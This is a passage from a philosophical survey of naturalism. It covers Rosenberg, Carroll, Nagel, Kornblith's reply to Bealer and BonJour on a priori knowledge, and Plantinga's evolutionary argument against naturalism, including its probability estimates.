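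He also argues that the brain does not store information in sentences, so people have no beliefs or desires that are about anything. In his view, words therefore have no meaning, since their meaning would depend on what speakers believe and want. He also denies that any self lasts through a person's life. He thinks history is useless as a guide to the future because people and institutions keep adapting to one another, as in an arms race.

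Rosenberg's argument about morality is more careful. Nearly everyone shares some core moral rules, and he thinks that only natural selection could have made them so common. If the rules are also correct, it can't be a coincidence that selection favoured them. Either they are correct because selection favoured them, or selection favoured them because they are correct. He rejects the first option because selection can also favour racist and patriarchal rules, and the second because selection favours useful beliefs whether or not they are true. He concludes that the rules are not correct and only feel correct to us. He calls this view "nice nihilism" because selection has made most of us fairly kind.

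Copp's view that being good just is promoting cooperation offers a way to avoid this problem, since selection would then have favoured some rules because of the same feature that makes them correct. Racist rules show that selection can favour incorrect rules, but Copp does not claim otherwise. Rosenberg needs an argument against this kind of moral naturalism, and his summary does not contain one.

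Several philosophers replied beneath the summary. Michael McKenna pointed out that no part of his car can go fast by itself, but the car can. Particles without purposes might likewise make up people who have them. Tamler Sommers, a former student of Rosenberg's, wrote that natural selection may explain why he loves his daughter without making it false that he loves her. Michael Gillespie thought the essay defeated itself, because by its own account it could not mean what he took it to mean. Rosenberg could answer that his words are meant only to change readers' brains. But he also wants readers to trust physics because it is right about the world, and if no thought or sentence is about anything, physicists' theories are not about particles.

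*Scientia ad Absurdum*, a First Things review of the book in which Rosenberg developed these ideas, agrees that his conclusions follow from his premises and rejects the premises for that reason. McKenna allows that the physical facts fix everything else and denies only that this abolishes purposes, which suggests that the conclusions do not follow. Pigliucci (2012), in *Is science all you need?*, similarly accepts some of Rosenberg's answers but thinks he relies too heavily on provisional scientific findings.

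In an abstract on the University of Oslo's website, Rosenberg says that failing to reconcile science with our other views would be good evidence that those views are wrong. How strong this evidence is depends on how hard people have tried and how well supported the other views are. For example, most people have better evidence that they want lunch than that the brain could not store such a desire. If Rosenberg stopped inferring "it is not real" from "physics fixes it", he would keep his physicalism but lose nearly everything distinctive in his worldview. He would lose the physicalism too if basic experience turned out to exist.

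The physicist Sean Carroll starts from similar physics and rejects that step. He calls his worldview "poetic naturalism". In *The Big Picture* (Preposterous Universe, 2016), a post about his book of the same name, he writes that there is one natural world and many valid ways of talking about it. Barnes (2016) reviews the book in *Good God!* and lists its main claims. The world follows unbroken patterns, the laws of nature, and observation is the only reliable way to learn about it. People may talk about the world in different ways, but a good way of talking cannot contradict the facts or any other good way. Carroll adds that the best way on a given occasion depends on our purposes.

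Carroll told Scientific American that if tables and chairs are real, then so are consciousness and free will, because all of them belong to useful ways of talking about the universe. But usefulness is not enough to make something real, since navigators find it useful to imagine the stars on a rotating sphere that does not exist. Carroll can reply that his rule excludes the sphere because it is inconsistent with astronomy, while free will is consistent with physics. Rosenberg would deny that free will is consistent with physics, so Carroll has to settle that question before he can call free will real.

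Carroll's view gives less help with morality. If our purposes decide which way of talking is best, slave owners and abolitionists might each have the best way of talking for their own purposes. Carroll accepts that people construct moral rules rather than discover them, so he cannot say that the slave owners overlooked a moral fact.

He can revise any one way of talking without giving up the others. For example, he could stop talking about free will if that proved useless. The claim that there is only one world, with laws that nothing breaks, matters much more to him. He uses it to argue that there is no life after death, since a person's memories depend on the arrangement of atoms in the brain and cannot leave when the body dies. Evidence that memories survive death would therefore threaten his whole worldview.

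### Wider ideas of nature

Rosenberg and Carroll both take physics as the authority on what the one world is like. John McDowell, Mario De Caro and David Macarthur hold that nature includes more than scientists describe, a view called liberal naturalism. In *Mind and World* (1994), McDowell argues that human beings acquire a "second nature" as they grow up. A child learns, for example, that a friend's distress is a reason to help, and responding to such reasons becomes as natural to her as walking. He thinks her upbringing lets her see these reasons but does not create them.

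Macarthur argues that scientific naturalists must accept that some non-scientific understanding is legitimate. They accept truths about minds, meaning and morals, and he thinks people can understand some of these only by judging what someone ought to think or do. For example, a brain scan may show that a patient is afraid, but not that her fear is justified. Naturalists who accept that it is justified, while saying that only scientific understanding is legitimate, contradict themselves.

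Naturalists like Copp could reply that "justified" refers to a natural fact about the patient's situation, such as the danger she is in. If they are right, liberal naturalists lose their main argument but need not give up naturalism. Cottingham raises a harder objection. He thinks that upbringing explains how people come to have values but not what makes the values right. If liberal naturalists cannot answer him without God, they must give up either the authority of values or their opposition to the supernatural.

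In *God, Value and Nature* (2014), Fiona Ellis accepts McDowell's case against letting scientists alone decide what nature contains, and argues that naturalists who make room for value in this way have no good reason to exclude God. A liberal naturalist can answer that accepting some things science doesn't describe does not commit them to accepting God, because almost everyone recognises that a friend's distress matters, whereas people disagree about whether God exists and what God is like.

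Cottingham also defends a theistic naturalism, on which the natural world and human nature bear the stamp of the divine. He finds the evidence of the wider universe inconclusive, since theists feel the same awe at the night sky as atheists such as Richard Dawkins but describe it differently, so he argues from human nature. Anyone who inquires has to assume that human minds can discover what is true and good, but he thinks natural selection gives us no reason to expect such minds. He quotes the atheist philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought evolution had left human beings "to some degree a mess". Cottingham concludes that we must have faith in something like theistic naturalism or fall into "cognitive and moral paralysis".

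Like Enoch's argument from deliberation, this argument moves from what we need to believe to what we should accept as true. We may need to trust our minds, but we can do so without a view about where they came from. Oppy also replies that our faculties are reliable in some areas and not in others. People agree about everyday objects, and scientists reach agreement by checking one another's work, but religion and philosophy have no such agreement. We might expect roughly this pattern if our minds evolved, and it would be more puzzling if God had directed them towards truth and goodness.

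Cottingham doubts that anyone can prove God's existence by metaphysical argument, so without the argument from human nature he has only the standoff about the universe. Even if he is right, his view is not naturalism in the sense that Draper, Plantinga and Oppy debate, because it implies that a divine mind, or something like one, comes before nature.

### Nagel's attack on the whole picture

Thomas Nagel, an atheist, agrees with Cottingham that materialists cannot explain minds that recognise truth and value. In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012) he argued that the materialist and Darwinian account of nature is almost certainly false, at least as an account of everything.

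Nagel begins with consciousness, arguing that no physical description captures what an experience is like. If he is right, a purely physical account of evolution explains animals' bodies and behaviour but not why there is anything it is like to be an animal. He adds that conscious creatures are too remarkable to have appeared by accident, and that a satisfying account should show that they did not.

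Nagel's second topic is reason. People can follow a proof and see that its conclusion must be true, and he doubts that we can explain this ability as a by-product of survival. His third is value. He thinks pain is really bad, not just something we evolved to dislike. Sharon Street had argued that if Darwinians are right about where our moral attitudes came from, we should give up moral realism. Nagel agreed that the two conflict, but concluded that the Darwinian account of our moral judgements must be false because moral realism is true.

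Nagel suggested that nature might contain teleological laws, which make the development of life and mind more likely without God or anyone else intending it. Since no mind designed these laws, he could still say that every agent depends on something mindless. He attacks the stronger worldview of physicalists such as Rosenberg for leaving out the things Rosenberg says are not real.

Critics first objected that few people hold the view Nagel attacked. Brian Leiter and Michael Weisberg, reviewing the book in *The Nation*, said that most philosophers long ago gave up the idea of reducing every science to physics. John Dupré, whose review Cottingham quotes, thinks that philosophers who work closely with the sciences have almost entirely rejected it. This only partly answers Nagel because, as Cottingham points out, people can deny that biology translates into physics and still hold that nothing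 exists apart from the world physicists describe. Nagel's question about experience applies to them as well.

The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober questioned Nagel's demand that remarkable facts should turn out to have been likely. An explanation can be good even if it shows that the event was improbable. A genealogist may explain how a woman's ancestors met, although two centuries earlier her birth was very unlikely. Without this demand, Nagel has less reason to look for laws that favour life and mind. Sober's objection does not affect Nagel's claim that experience is not physical, but Chalmers, a naturalist, accepts that claim without teleology.

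H. Allen Orr, a biologist who reviewed the book for *The New York Review of Books*, shared some of Nagel's puzzlement about consciousness. But he pointed out that even if brains produce experience, evolved creatures may be unable to understand how. This is possible, but the same reply could be used to excuse any theory's failure to explain something.

The argument from value depends most on which naturalism Nagel's readers accept. Someone who holds only Oppy's four claims can give up moral realism, or identify goodness with something natural, and change nothing else. The argument is harder for liberal naturalists to answer, because they share Nagel's confidence that reasons are real and also accept that human beings evolved. They have to explain how evolved creatures came to recognise such reasons. Nagel's own explanation is that the universe tends towards creatures who can, but he was not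 confident that the idea of purpose without intention makes sense, and said only that he did not see why it should not.

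## Whether naturalism undermines itself by rejecting a priori knowledge

Nagel doubted that naturalists can explain how people see that the conclusion of a proof must be true. Other critics argue that many naturalists contradict themselves whenever they use a proof or any other reasoning. These critics are attacking the view that all knowledge rests on experience, which many naturalists took from Quine. Metaphysical naturalism as Oppy or Draper defines it does not include this view. Jackson, for example, thinks that the world is physical and that philosophers can learn much by analysing concepts. But naturalists have a reason to distrust a priori knowledge, because a faculty that discovers truths without contact with their subject matter seems to them no better than the special intuition that Papineau rejects in mathematics and ethics.

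Rea's claim that a research programme cannot refute itself does not help much here, because people can break a programme's rules as easily as they can contradict a thesis.

### Bealer's two arguments

George Bealer, an American philosopher, made the best-known version of the charge in his contribution to Bealer and Strawson's *The Incoherence of Empiricism* (1992). He took Quine to hold three principles: that a person's evidence consists only of experiences and observations, that a theory is justified if it belongs to the simplest overall theory that explains most of that evidence, and that the natural sciences, with the logic and mathematics they need, are that simplest theory.

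One of Bealer's arguments is about intuitions. Suppose a man drives past fields of what look like sheep and believes there is a sheep in the pasture. The animals are white poodles, but by chance one real sheep is hidden among them. His belief is true and reasonable, yet it seems obvious that he does not know it. Philosophers treat this intuition as good evidence against the old theory that knowledge is justified true belief.

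Bealer calls such a reaction an intuition. It is a way things seem, and it can persist after we stop believing it, as an optical illusion does. An intuition is a priori, in his sense, if it also seems that things could not be otherwise. We expect a house to fall if someone digs away the ground beneath it, but we can imagine it staying up. We cannot imagine that a statement is true and that its denial is true as well. His argument runs roughly as follows:

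1. Empiricists accept only experience and observation as evidence.
2. But they use intuitions as evidence when they decide what counts as an observation, an explanation or a good theory.
3. So they do not follow their own principle.
4. If they reply that intuitions only suggest ideas to them and are not evidence, then these intuitions are either reliable or unreliable.
5. If they are unreliable, so are the theories that empiricists build with their help.
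6. If they are reliable, so is the intuition that intuitions are evidence, and empiricism is false.

Step 5 needs some defence, because people often correct their unreliable judgements. A woman with an astigmatism misjudges shapes, but she can discover this by comparing what she sees with what she feels. Bealer thinks that people can't correct mistakes about what counts as an observation or a good explanation in this way, because they would have to use the same mistaken standards to find them. *Bursting Bealer's Bubble*, which appeared online in 2020, replies that his argument begs the question against Quine by assuming foundationalism, the view that knowledge needs a secure base. Quine thought that people can revise any of their beliefs, including their standards, in light of the rest.

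Bealer's other argument is about vocabulary:

1. According to Quine's principles, a statement is justified only if it belongs to the natural sciences in their simplest form.
2. In that form, the sciences do not contain the words "justified", "evidence" or "simplest", or any means of defining them.
3. Quine's principles contain these words.
4. So Quine's principles do not belong to the sciences in their simplest form.
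5. So Quine's principles are not justified by their own standard.

A follower of Quine could replace "justified" with a scientific term, perhaps a complicated description of behaviour and brain states. But she would have to say that the new term means much the same as the old one, and Quine thought that the simplest form of science has no place for claims about meaning. Bealer argues that without such a claim we have no reason to think the new term has anything to do with justification.

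Albert Casullo, an epistemologist sympathetic to a priori knowledge, sets this argument aside in *Intuition, Thought Experiments, and the A Priori* (2012) because it applies only to a narrow kind of empiricism. Most empiricists today reject step 2. They think scientists should decide whether the sciences need claims about meaning, and that philosophers cannot rule out such claims in advance.

### BonJour and Garcia on reasoning

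Laurence BonJour called the rejection of a priori justification "intellectual suicide". His argument does not depend on Quine's idea of science. Casullo (2000) reconstructs it in *The Coherence of Empiricism* from BonJour's *In Defense of Pure Reason* (1998). Experience tells us about particular things at particular times. To learn anything further, such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow, we have to infer it, and inferences rely on general principles. Experience of particular cases can't justify a general principle directly, because the principle covers cases nobody has experienced. So either we know some principles a priori or we have no good reason to believe anything beyond our immediate experience.

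Casullo thinks the same argument threatens BonJour. Suppose someone has an insight that nothing can be red and green all over. If her insight is only about particular red and green things, then, like experience, it does not cover every case. If she grasps redness and greenness themselves, BonJour has to explain this grasp without comparing it to seeing, and Casullo finds that he does not. This leaves empiricists no worse off than their opponents, though it does not show that either side can justify its principles.

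Garcia (2015), in *Can a Case for Naturalism Be Naturalized?*, applies the charge to arguments for naturalism. He thinks we can rewrite any such argument in the form "if P, then naturalism is true; P; so naturalism is true", which is called modus ponens. This form is valid, meaning that the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. Garcia asks how a naturalist who holds that all facts are physical and all knowledge is empirical could know that modus ponens is valid.

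Garcia's example is the cartoon rooster Foghorn Leghorn, who drops an egg, remembers that all dropped eggs break, and concludes that this one broke. If he has studied logic, he can also notice that his reasoning was valid, but not from anything he has observed about eggs. He could try to prove that modus ponens is valid, but the proof would rely on some form of inference that he would have to justify in turn. Garcia concludes that the naturalist either has no justification for her inference, faces an endless series of justifications, or has an a priori insight that her own view forbids.

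In *There Is No Pure Empirical Reasoning*, Huemer makes a similar point about prior probabilities, arguing that observation, logic and conceptual analysis cannot justify them. For example, no observation supports Draper's judgement that source physicalism and source idealism start out equally probable, so a naturalist who thinks all knowledge is empirical cannot simply adopt it.

### Kornblith's rock collector

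The naturalist Hilary Kornblith gives the fullest reply to Bealer in *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature* (2002). He accepts that philosophers of every kind use intuitions as evidence and have learned from them, but he denies that the intuitions are a priori.

He compares a philosopher to someone who collects an interesting kind of stone. The collector begins with obvious samples, without knowing what they have in common. She already knows enough to pay attention to hardness and ignore size. As she learns more, she may find that some of her samples are of a different kind. She can also say whether an imaginary stone would belong in her collection without examining anything, but nobody would conclude that her knowledge of stones is a priori.

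Kornblith thinks that our reaction to the driver and the poodles is a judgement of the same kind. It comes quickly and most people share it, because they share much background knowledge about how people find things out. We are not aware of using this knowledge, so the judgement seems to come from nowhere. If Kornblith is right, a naturalist who relies on intuitions is relying indirectly on experience, and step 3 of Bealer's argument does not follow. She can also accept step 6, because treating intuitions as evidence is compatible with empiricism if they come from experience.

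Changes in intuitions about knowledge help support this account. Descartes thought that knowledge requires certainty because he believed the sciences could not achieve lasting results without it. Scientists then achieved such results without certainty, and almost everyone now finds it obvious that we can know things we are not certain of. Kornblith thinks we learned this from experience, though it has come to look like an insight into the nature of knowledge.

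He also thinks that intuitions should matter less as theories improve. Chemists did not start by carefully describing what ordinary people thought about chemicals, and he sees no reason why epistemologists should start with what ordinary people think about knowledge. A theory also does not have to fit every case someone can imagine. A geologist can ignore an imaginary rock whose colour and hardness could not occur together under the laws of nature.

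Casullo finds this reply inconclusive. Kornblith stresses that intuitions are open to correction, but so are a priori beliefs. The logician Gottlob Frege accepted the principle that every condition determines a set until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from it. Russell's proof did not rely on observation, and Frege's earlier belief could have been a priori even though it was wrong. Casullo agrees that an intuition would not be a priori if empirical background knowledge had shaped it. But whether this happens is a question for psychologists, and Kornblith offers no psychological evidence that it does.

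The same criticism applies to Bealer. He calls an intuition a priori because it seems necessary, but how an intuition feels does not show what produced it. Casullo adds that the intuition about the poodle case may not even seem necessary, since it just seems that the driver does not know. So neither Bealer nor Kornblith has shown whether naturalists rely on anything other than experience. The example of certainty gives Kornblith some advantage on intuitions about knowledge, but it has little bearing on intuitions in logic.

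Bealer also compares empiricists to people who trust their eyes and arbitrarily ignore their sense of touch. The comparison is a fair warning to anyone who thinks fewer basic sources of evidence are always better, but it doesn't apply to Kornblith, who keeps intuitions and disagrees only about where they come from.

### Ravens, plovers and the word "knowledge"

Kornblith answers Bealer's argument about vocabulary by saying that a term is legitimate if it belongs to a successful empirical theory. The theory need not be physics. Biologists talk about predators and sociologists about classes, though neither is a term of physics. So the question is whether any successful theory needs the word "knowledge".

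Kornblith thinks that cognitive ethology, the study of animal minds, needs the concept of knowledge. Cognitive ethologists explain a good deal of behaviour by what animals believe and want. For example, piping plovers lure predators away from their nests, and ravens distract a hawk to steal its egg. To explain what one bird does on one occasion, we need only say what it believes. But to explain why the species has survived, we have to say that its members regularly form true beliefs about their surroundings, since a few lucky guesses would not be enough. Kornblith concludes that the explanation requires true beliefs produced by a reliable process, which he identifies with knowledge.

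Kornblith calls knowledge a natural kind, like water or gold, meaning a group of properties that stay together when circumstances change and so allow us to make predictions. An animal's reliable ways of forming beliefs help it survive, so natural selection preserves them. If he is right, epistemologists are studying something in the world that existed before anyone had a word for it.

Critics have focused on this part of the reply. Paul Roth, reviewing *Knowledge and its Place in Nature*, is a naturalist and agrees with Kornblith about intuitions. But he doubts that ethologists need to mention knowledge. We can predict that ravens will try to steal an egg just by knowing that ravens do such things, and he can't see what we add by saying that the ravens know something. He also argues that reliability is not a natural kind. We can say what water is made of, but reliable systems have no physical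 feature in common, and we discover which systems are reliable only by seeing how well they work.

*A Naturalistic Account of Intuitions* (2007), a handout for a Harvard philosophy course, raises a different difficulty. Even if ethologists need the concept of reliably produced true belief, they do not need to call it knowledge. Kornblith therefore needs a further reason to identify the two, and he seems to rely on armchair reasoning to supply it. The handout suggests that finding the best account of natural kinds also depends heavily on intuition, so Bealer's first argument may apply again.

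Cockram (2014), in *Challenging Exclusionary Naturalism*, argues that Kornblith's naturalism defeats itself. We can't point to knowledge as a collector points to a stone, so we have to decide which creatures know things before we can study what they have in common. Cockram thinks we can do this only by consulting our concept of knowledge a priori. But Kornblith holds that concepts can misrepresent the world. Cockram concludes that by Kornblith's own standards, he has no more reason to trust his theory than the theories of the armchair philosophers he criticises.

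Cockram is right that we need some way of picking out the first cases, but wrong that it must be a priori. Doctors recognised measles long before anyone had heard of viruses, using a rough idea of the disease that they had formed from experience and could correct. Kornblith openly relies on rough judgements of this sort about knowledge. Calling them a priori assumes the answer to the question on which he and Bealer disagree.

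The handout's objection is harder to answer, since no ethologist has discovered that reliable true belief is what philosophers were talking about when they discussed knowledge. Kornblith supports this claim by arguing that rival accounts fail to fit even the cases their own defenders regard as clear. His argument therefore relies on philosophers' judgements as well as on animal behaviour, though he can say that the judgements are empirical too.

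Kornblith can answer Bealer without winning this dispute. Bealer charged that naturalists' own standards rule out the terms they use to state their view. They can meet this charge with an account of those terms that satisfies their standards, even if the account turns out to be false. Kornblith has such an account of "knowledge", and it extends easily to "justified", which he also explains by reliability. He says less about "simplest", which ethologists don't need, so naturalists would have to account for it in some other way, perhaps by studying how scientists choose between theories.

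### What people find when they reflect

BonJour objects to Kornblith that reliability is the wrong standard for justification. As an internalist, BonJour thinks a belief is justified only if the believer can find a good reason for it by reflecting. Kornblith, an externalist, thinks a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer knows this.

In *Reply to Bermudez and BonJour* (*Philosophical Studies* 127, 2006), Kornblith cites psychologists' experiments on what reflection achieves. In studies of the position effect, participants asked to choose the best of several products, which were in fact identical, strongly preferred the ones on the right. When researchers asked why, participants said the product was better made and often mentioned particular features. Similarly, people who used the same laundry detergent from containers of different colours reported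 that some of it worked far better.

Kornblith points out that these people had the kind of reasons that internalists ask for. After reflecting, they still held their mistaken belief and were more confident of it. If reflection often does this, he sees little reason to make it a condition of knowledge.

BonJour replied that the reasons could not have been easy to invent, so there was probably a delay between the preference and the reasons, which careful people would notice given enough time. Kornblith answers that the experiments do not support this. Nothing seems wrong to the people who make the mistake, and their reasons would be good ones if the products differed. Even if they would eventually have discovered the mistake, an internalist has to say that their belief was justified until then.

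This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that reflection makes beliefs more reliable. BonJour could accept it and still say that reflection gives people reasons they can recognise as reasons. Most of his case rests on this second idea, and he used it against the experiments themselves, asking whether the psychologists, or Kornblith, have good reasons to trust the studies. If a psychologist defends her conclusion by citing her other beliefs, and neither she nor her audience can find out by reflection whether her inference is reliable, BonJour thinks that none of them can tell whether the conclusion is true.

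Kornblith replies that a person can tell whether something is so if she responds appropriately to whether it is so. A mother might always know from the footsteps on the stairs which of her sons has come home, without being able to say how she knows or ever having checked how often she is right. On BonJour's account, she cannot tell which son it is. Kornblith thinks that someone who "can't tell" either has no belief about the matter or is often mistaken, and neither is true of the mother.

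Kornblith also argues that BonJour's standard for good reasons is too high for anyone to meet, and quotes two of BonJour's own concessions. In a 2002 introduction to epistemology, BonJour allowed that we have no good internalist reasons for relying on memory. We need memory to follow any argument longer than a few lines, so by that standard very little of what we believe would be justified. In the book that accuses empiricists of intellectual suicide, BonJour also admitted that even a priori justification has "an externalist dimension".

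The concession about memory supports this conclusion better than the other concession does. A priori justification can have an externalist dimension and still be partly internal, and BonJour might hold that people have good reasons as long as part of their justification is open to reflection. But then he cannot object to empiricists merely because part of their justification is not open to reflection.

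Garcia has a related objection to externalism. He thinks a naturalist might be justified in believing naturalism because a reliable process led her to it, but could never be justified in believing that she was justified. This is too strong. On an externalist view, her second belief is also justified if a reliable process produced it, and she does not need a third belief for the second to be justified. She cannot prove her reliability to a critic without relying on the abilities the critic doubts, but neither can BonJour, who has no independent proof that his memory works.

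### Papineau on armchair philosophy

Papineau also denies that naturalists rely on a priori knowledge in philosophy, but his explanation gives armchair reflection a larger and more permanent role. In "The Poverty of Analysis" (2009) he argued that philosophical claims are synthetic, not true by definition, and need the same kind of support from experience as scientific theories. He had already written in his 1993 book, which Garcia quotes, that philosophers should bring "coherence and order" to the assumptions we use to explain the empirical world.

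On this view, philosophers seldom lack data. They usually have a set of beliefs that each seem well supported but cannot all be true. These beliefs already draw on experience, and philosophers can do the remaining work of untangling them by thinking. Galileo did something similar in physics. Followers of Aristotle believed that heavier bodies fall faster. Galileo imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. The light stone should slow the heavy one, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair is also heavier than the heavy stone, so it should fall faster. He could find the contradiction without dropping anything, although the beliefs that produced it came from watching things fall.

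The case of the poodles fits this description fairly well. We believe both that knowledge is justified true belief and that the driver does not know. We notice the conflict when someone tells the story, and we give up the theory because we are more confident about the case. Papineau can say that this confidence comes from our experience of people who were right by luck. Like Kornblith's, his reply then depends on a claim about where our judgements come from, which psychologists could in principle test.

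His account explains how philosophy can be as empirical as he says and still make progress without experiments. But untangling beliefs takes logic. Galileo had to see that his opponents' beliefs led to a contradiction and that a contradiction cannot be true. Even if all those beliefs came from experience, it does not follow that this logical knowledge did.

### Whether experience can justify logic

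We can reason well without knowing any logic. In his 2006 reply, Kornblith mentions an example that medieval philosophers called the syllogism of the dog. A dog chasing its prey comes to a fork in the path, sniffs the left branch, finds no scent, and runs down the other without sniffing. It behaves as though it had reasoned that the prey went left or right, did not go left, and so went right. Young children make such inferences too, long before they understand what it is for a statement to be true or false. Kornblith concludes that people and animals can respond to the logical structure of their beliefs without having any beliefs about logical structure.

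This answers a large part of Garcia's challenge. Garcia accepts that the rooster can be justified in believing that the egg broke without knowing that his reasoning is valid. Likewise, a naturalist can be justified in believing naturalism without knowing that modus ponens is valid. Garcia describes the validity of modus ponens as a hidden premise of any case for naturalism, but Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 why we should not treat a rule of inference as a premise. If we add "modus ponens is valid" to an argument, we still need a rule that takes us from the longer list of premises to the conclusion. If we add that rule as a premise too, we need yet another, and we never reach the conclusion. Everyone has to use some rules without first arguing for them, including people who believe in a priori insight.

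A naturalist will still want to say that modus ponens is a good rule, and Garcia can ask how she knows. In *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature*, Kornblith answers that good rules of inference are reliable ones, and that psychologists can find out which rules people use and how well they work. He thinks a priori standards are irrelevant. A rule can meet them and be useless in practice. For example, testing 60 independent beliefs for consistency by listing every combination of true and false would take more than a billion billion lines. And a rule that sometimes fails can still be good if it nearly always works in the circumstances people live in.

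The difficulty is that we have to use rules of inference to interpret the results. A defence of modus ponens might go like this: if modus ponens has worked in every case we have checked, it is probably reliable; it has; so it is probably reliable. This argument is itself an instance of modus ponens. Someone could defend a bad rule in the same way, such as the rule that lets us infer A from "if A, then B" and B. Its defender might say that if the rule is reliable, it will sometimes lead to true conclusions; it does; so it is reliable. This argument uses the bad rule just as the first uses modus ponens.

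An argument that uses the rule it supports therefore cannot show that the rule is good. But one of the two rules works better than the other in practice. Suppose that if it has rained, the street is wet. Someone who follows the bad rule will conclude from a wet street that it has rained, and will be wrong when a street cleaner wet it instead. She will keep making such mistakes, while people who use modus ponens on true premises will not. Noticing that her conclusion conflicts with what she sees also takes some logic, but as the dog shows, it doesn't take a theory of logic. So experience can give us a reason to prefer some rules to others, though not one that would persuade someone who refused to make any inferences.

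BonJour is in much the same position. In *The Coherence of Empiricism*, Casullo asks what reason there is to think that beliefs based on rational insight are likely to be true. An a priori argument for this would itself rely on rational insight. BonJour grants that he has no independent reason to offer, and says that demanding one means refusing to take rational insight seriously. Casullo points out that empiricists can defend their own standards in the same way. He suggests that believers in a priori knowledge should look for empirical evidence that rational insight is reliable. Naturalists could hardly object to evidence of that kind, and if it were found, they might have to accept that rational insight is reliable.

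Everyone therefore faces the problem of circularity, but empiricists have a special problem explaining how we know necessary truths. Garcia notes that it seems modus ponens could not possibly fail, and no number of successes would show that. Kornblith often compares philosophical discoveries to the discovery that water is H2O, which many philosophers regard as a necessary truth that we know from experience. But Casullo explains that Saul Kripke, whose work persuaded them, thought that we learn from experience that water is H2O and know a priori that if water is H2O, it is necessarily so. If Kripke was right, experience does not give us knowledge of necessity even in this case.

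Empiricists can respond that reliable rules are all we need and that the sense of necessity is only a feeling. Many naturalists will find it easier to say that modus ponens is true by definition, because a person who accepts "if P, then Q" and P but denies Q does not understand the word "if". Garcia, following BonJour, objects that we do not learn from observation what follows from a definition. This is correct, but it threatens only naturalists who deny all a priori knowledge. Naturalists mainly distrust a faculty that finds out about the world without contact with it, and understanding a word we learned from other people does not require such a faculty.

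A metaphysical naturalist can thus concede some a priori knowledge of logic without giving up the claim that all causes are natural. She must then explain how a physical brain comes to follow valid rules, which is easier than explaining how it could learn about non-natural moral facts. A pocket calculator adds correctly, although numbers have no effect on it, because engineers designed it to do so. Naturalists usually say that natural selection and upbringing similarly shaped brains to follow valid rules, but Plantinga argues that naturalists aren't justified in expecting this.

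## Plantinga's evolutionary argument against naturalism

Plantinga accepts that human beings evolved. He thinks that naturalists who believe this have a reason to distrust their own minds, and that theists do not, because God could have guided evolution to produce creatures capable of knowledge. He first published the argument in 1991 and has revised it several times. Cross, in *On Plantinga on Belief in Naturalism*, points out that Plantinga concludes that nobody who understands the argument can rationally believe both naturalism and evolution, not that naturalism is false.

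### The steps

Plantinga, in *Evolution versus Naturalism*, calls a faculty such as memory or perception reliable if the great bulk of the beliefs it produces are true. Let R be the claim that our faculties are reliable, N naturalism, and E the claim that we evolved in the way current biologists describe. The argument then runs:

1. The probability of R, given N and E, is low or inscrutable.
2. People who accept N and E, and see that step 1 is true, thereby acquire a defeater for R.
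3. A reason to doubt R is also a reason to doubt every belief that their faculties produce, including N and E.
4. Nothing can remove this defeater, because any argument for R would rely on the faculties in doubt.
5. So nobody who sees all this can rationally accept N and E together.

Plantinga adds that naturalists have no serious alternative to evolution, so they cannot rationally accept naturalism at all.

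A defeater is a reason to give up a belief, and it need not show that the belief is false. Suppose you conclude that a man swims well because you know he is a lifeguard. If you then learn that 45% of the lifeguards in his region swim badly, you have a defeater for your belief. If you also learn that he trained at a school that passes only excellent swimmers, you have a defeater for the defeater and can believe again that he swims well.

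A probability is inscrutable to someone who cannot estimate it at all. Plantinga imagines that you buy a thermometer and then discover that the factory's owner deliberately makes some of them unreliable. You don't know how many, so you cannot say how likely yours is to work. Plantinga thinks you should stop trusting it anyway.

A naturalist who had her faculties tested in a laboratory would have to trust her eyes and memory to learn the result. Plantinga quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who said it would be ridiculous to settle whether a man is honest by taking his own word for it.

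### Why Plantinga thinks the probability is low

Natural selection acts on animals' behavior, and on their beliefs only if those beliefs affect behavior. The philosopher Patricia Churchland wrote in 1987 that a nervous system's main job is to move the body in ways that help it survive, and that truth "definitely takes the hindmost". In an 1881 letter, Darwin admitted to a "horrid doubt" about whether a mind descended from lower animals can be trusted. Evan Fales and Omar Mirza have suggested that he was probably thinking of religious and philosophical convictions rather than everyday ones.

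Plantinga asks us to imagine creatures like ourselves who evolved without God. Their beliefs might have no effect on their behaviour, or might affect it only through the beliefs' physical properties and not through what they are about (their content). Content might also cause behaviour, either harmful or useful. Plantinga sets aside the harmful case as very unlikely.

Plantinga thinks materialists should expect a belief's content to have no effects. On their view, a belief is a structure of neurons, and its electrical and chemical properties make muscles contract. The same structure would apparently move the same muscles even if its content were different.

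Plantinga argues that even if the content of beliefs causes useful behaviour, the beliefs could be false, because behaviour also depends on desires. He imagines a prehistoric man called Paul who runs away from a tiger. Paul may want to stroke the tiger and believe that running away is the best way to do it. Or he may belong to a tribe that thinks every plant and animal is a witch. His beliefs about "that witch" would then all be false in one respect, but he would survive as well as anyone. Plantinga adds that naturalists think religious belief is false, nearly universal and useful.

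He puts rough numbers on this. Let C be the claim that content helps to cause behaviour, and suppose it has a probability of 0.3 if naturalism and evolution are true. Suppose also that R has a probability of 0.9 if C is true and 0.2 if it is false. Then

P(R | N and E) = (0.9 × 0.3) + (0.2 × 0.7) = 0.41

Plantinga calls the idea of an exact calculation laughable and says other reasonable figures would give much the same result. But in his own notes, if C is as likely as not, the result is 0.55, which is above the one half he treats as the limit of "low". The conclusion therefore depends on the 0.7, and his only reason for that figure is what he thinks materialism implies about beliefs.

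### A thousand independent beliefs

Many materialists reject the 0.7 probability that a belief's content doesn't affect behaviour. They say that having a certain content is the same as having certain neural properties, so if the neural properties move the muscles, the content does too. Plantinga replies that those properties would cause the same useful behaviour whether the belief was true or false, so each belief has a probability of about 0.5 of being true. If a creature has 1,000 independent beliefs, the probability that at least three quarters are true is then less than 1 in 10<sup>58</sup>.

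That figure is so tiny mostly because the beliefs are assumed to be independent. In the table, each belief still has a probability of 0.5, but beliefs come in groups of equal size, and those in a group are either all true or all false.

| How the 1,000 beliefs are grouped | Probability that at least 750 are true |
|---|---|
| Each belief is independent | Less than 1 in 10<sup>58</sup> |
| 100 groups of 10 | Less than 1 in a million |
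| 10 groups of 100 | 0.05 |
| 4 groups of 250 | 0.31 |
| One group | 0.50 |

A creature's beliefs are unlikely to be true or false independently of one another. It forms thousands of them through the same pair of eyes, so a fault in the eyes affects many at once. In his reply to Draper, Plantinga himself supposes that causal laws connect types of neural structure with types of content. If such a law gives a creature a true belief about one tiger, it will probably do the same for the next tiger.

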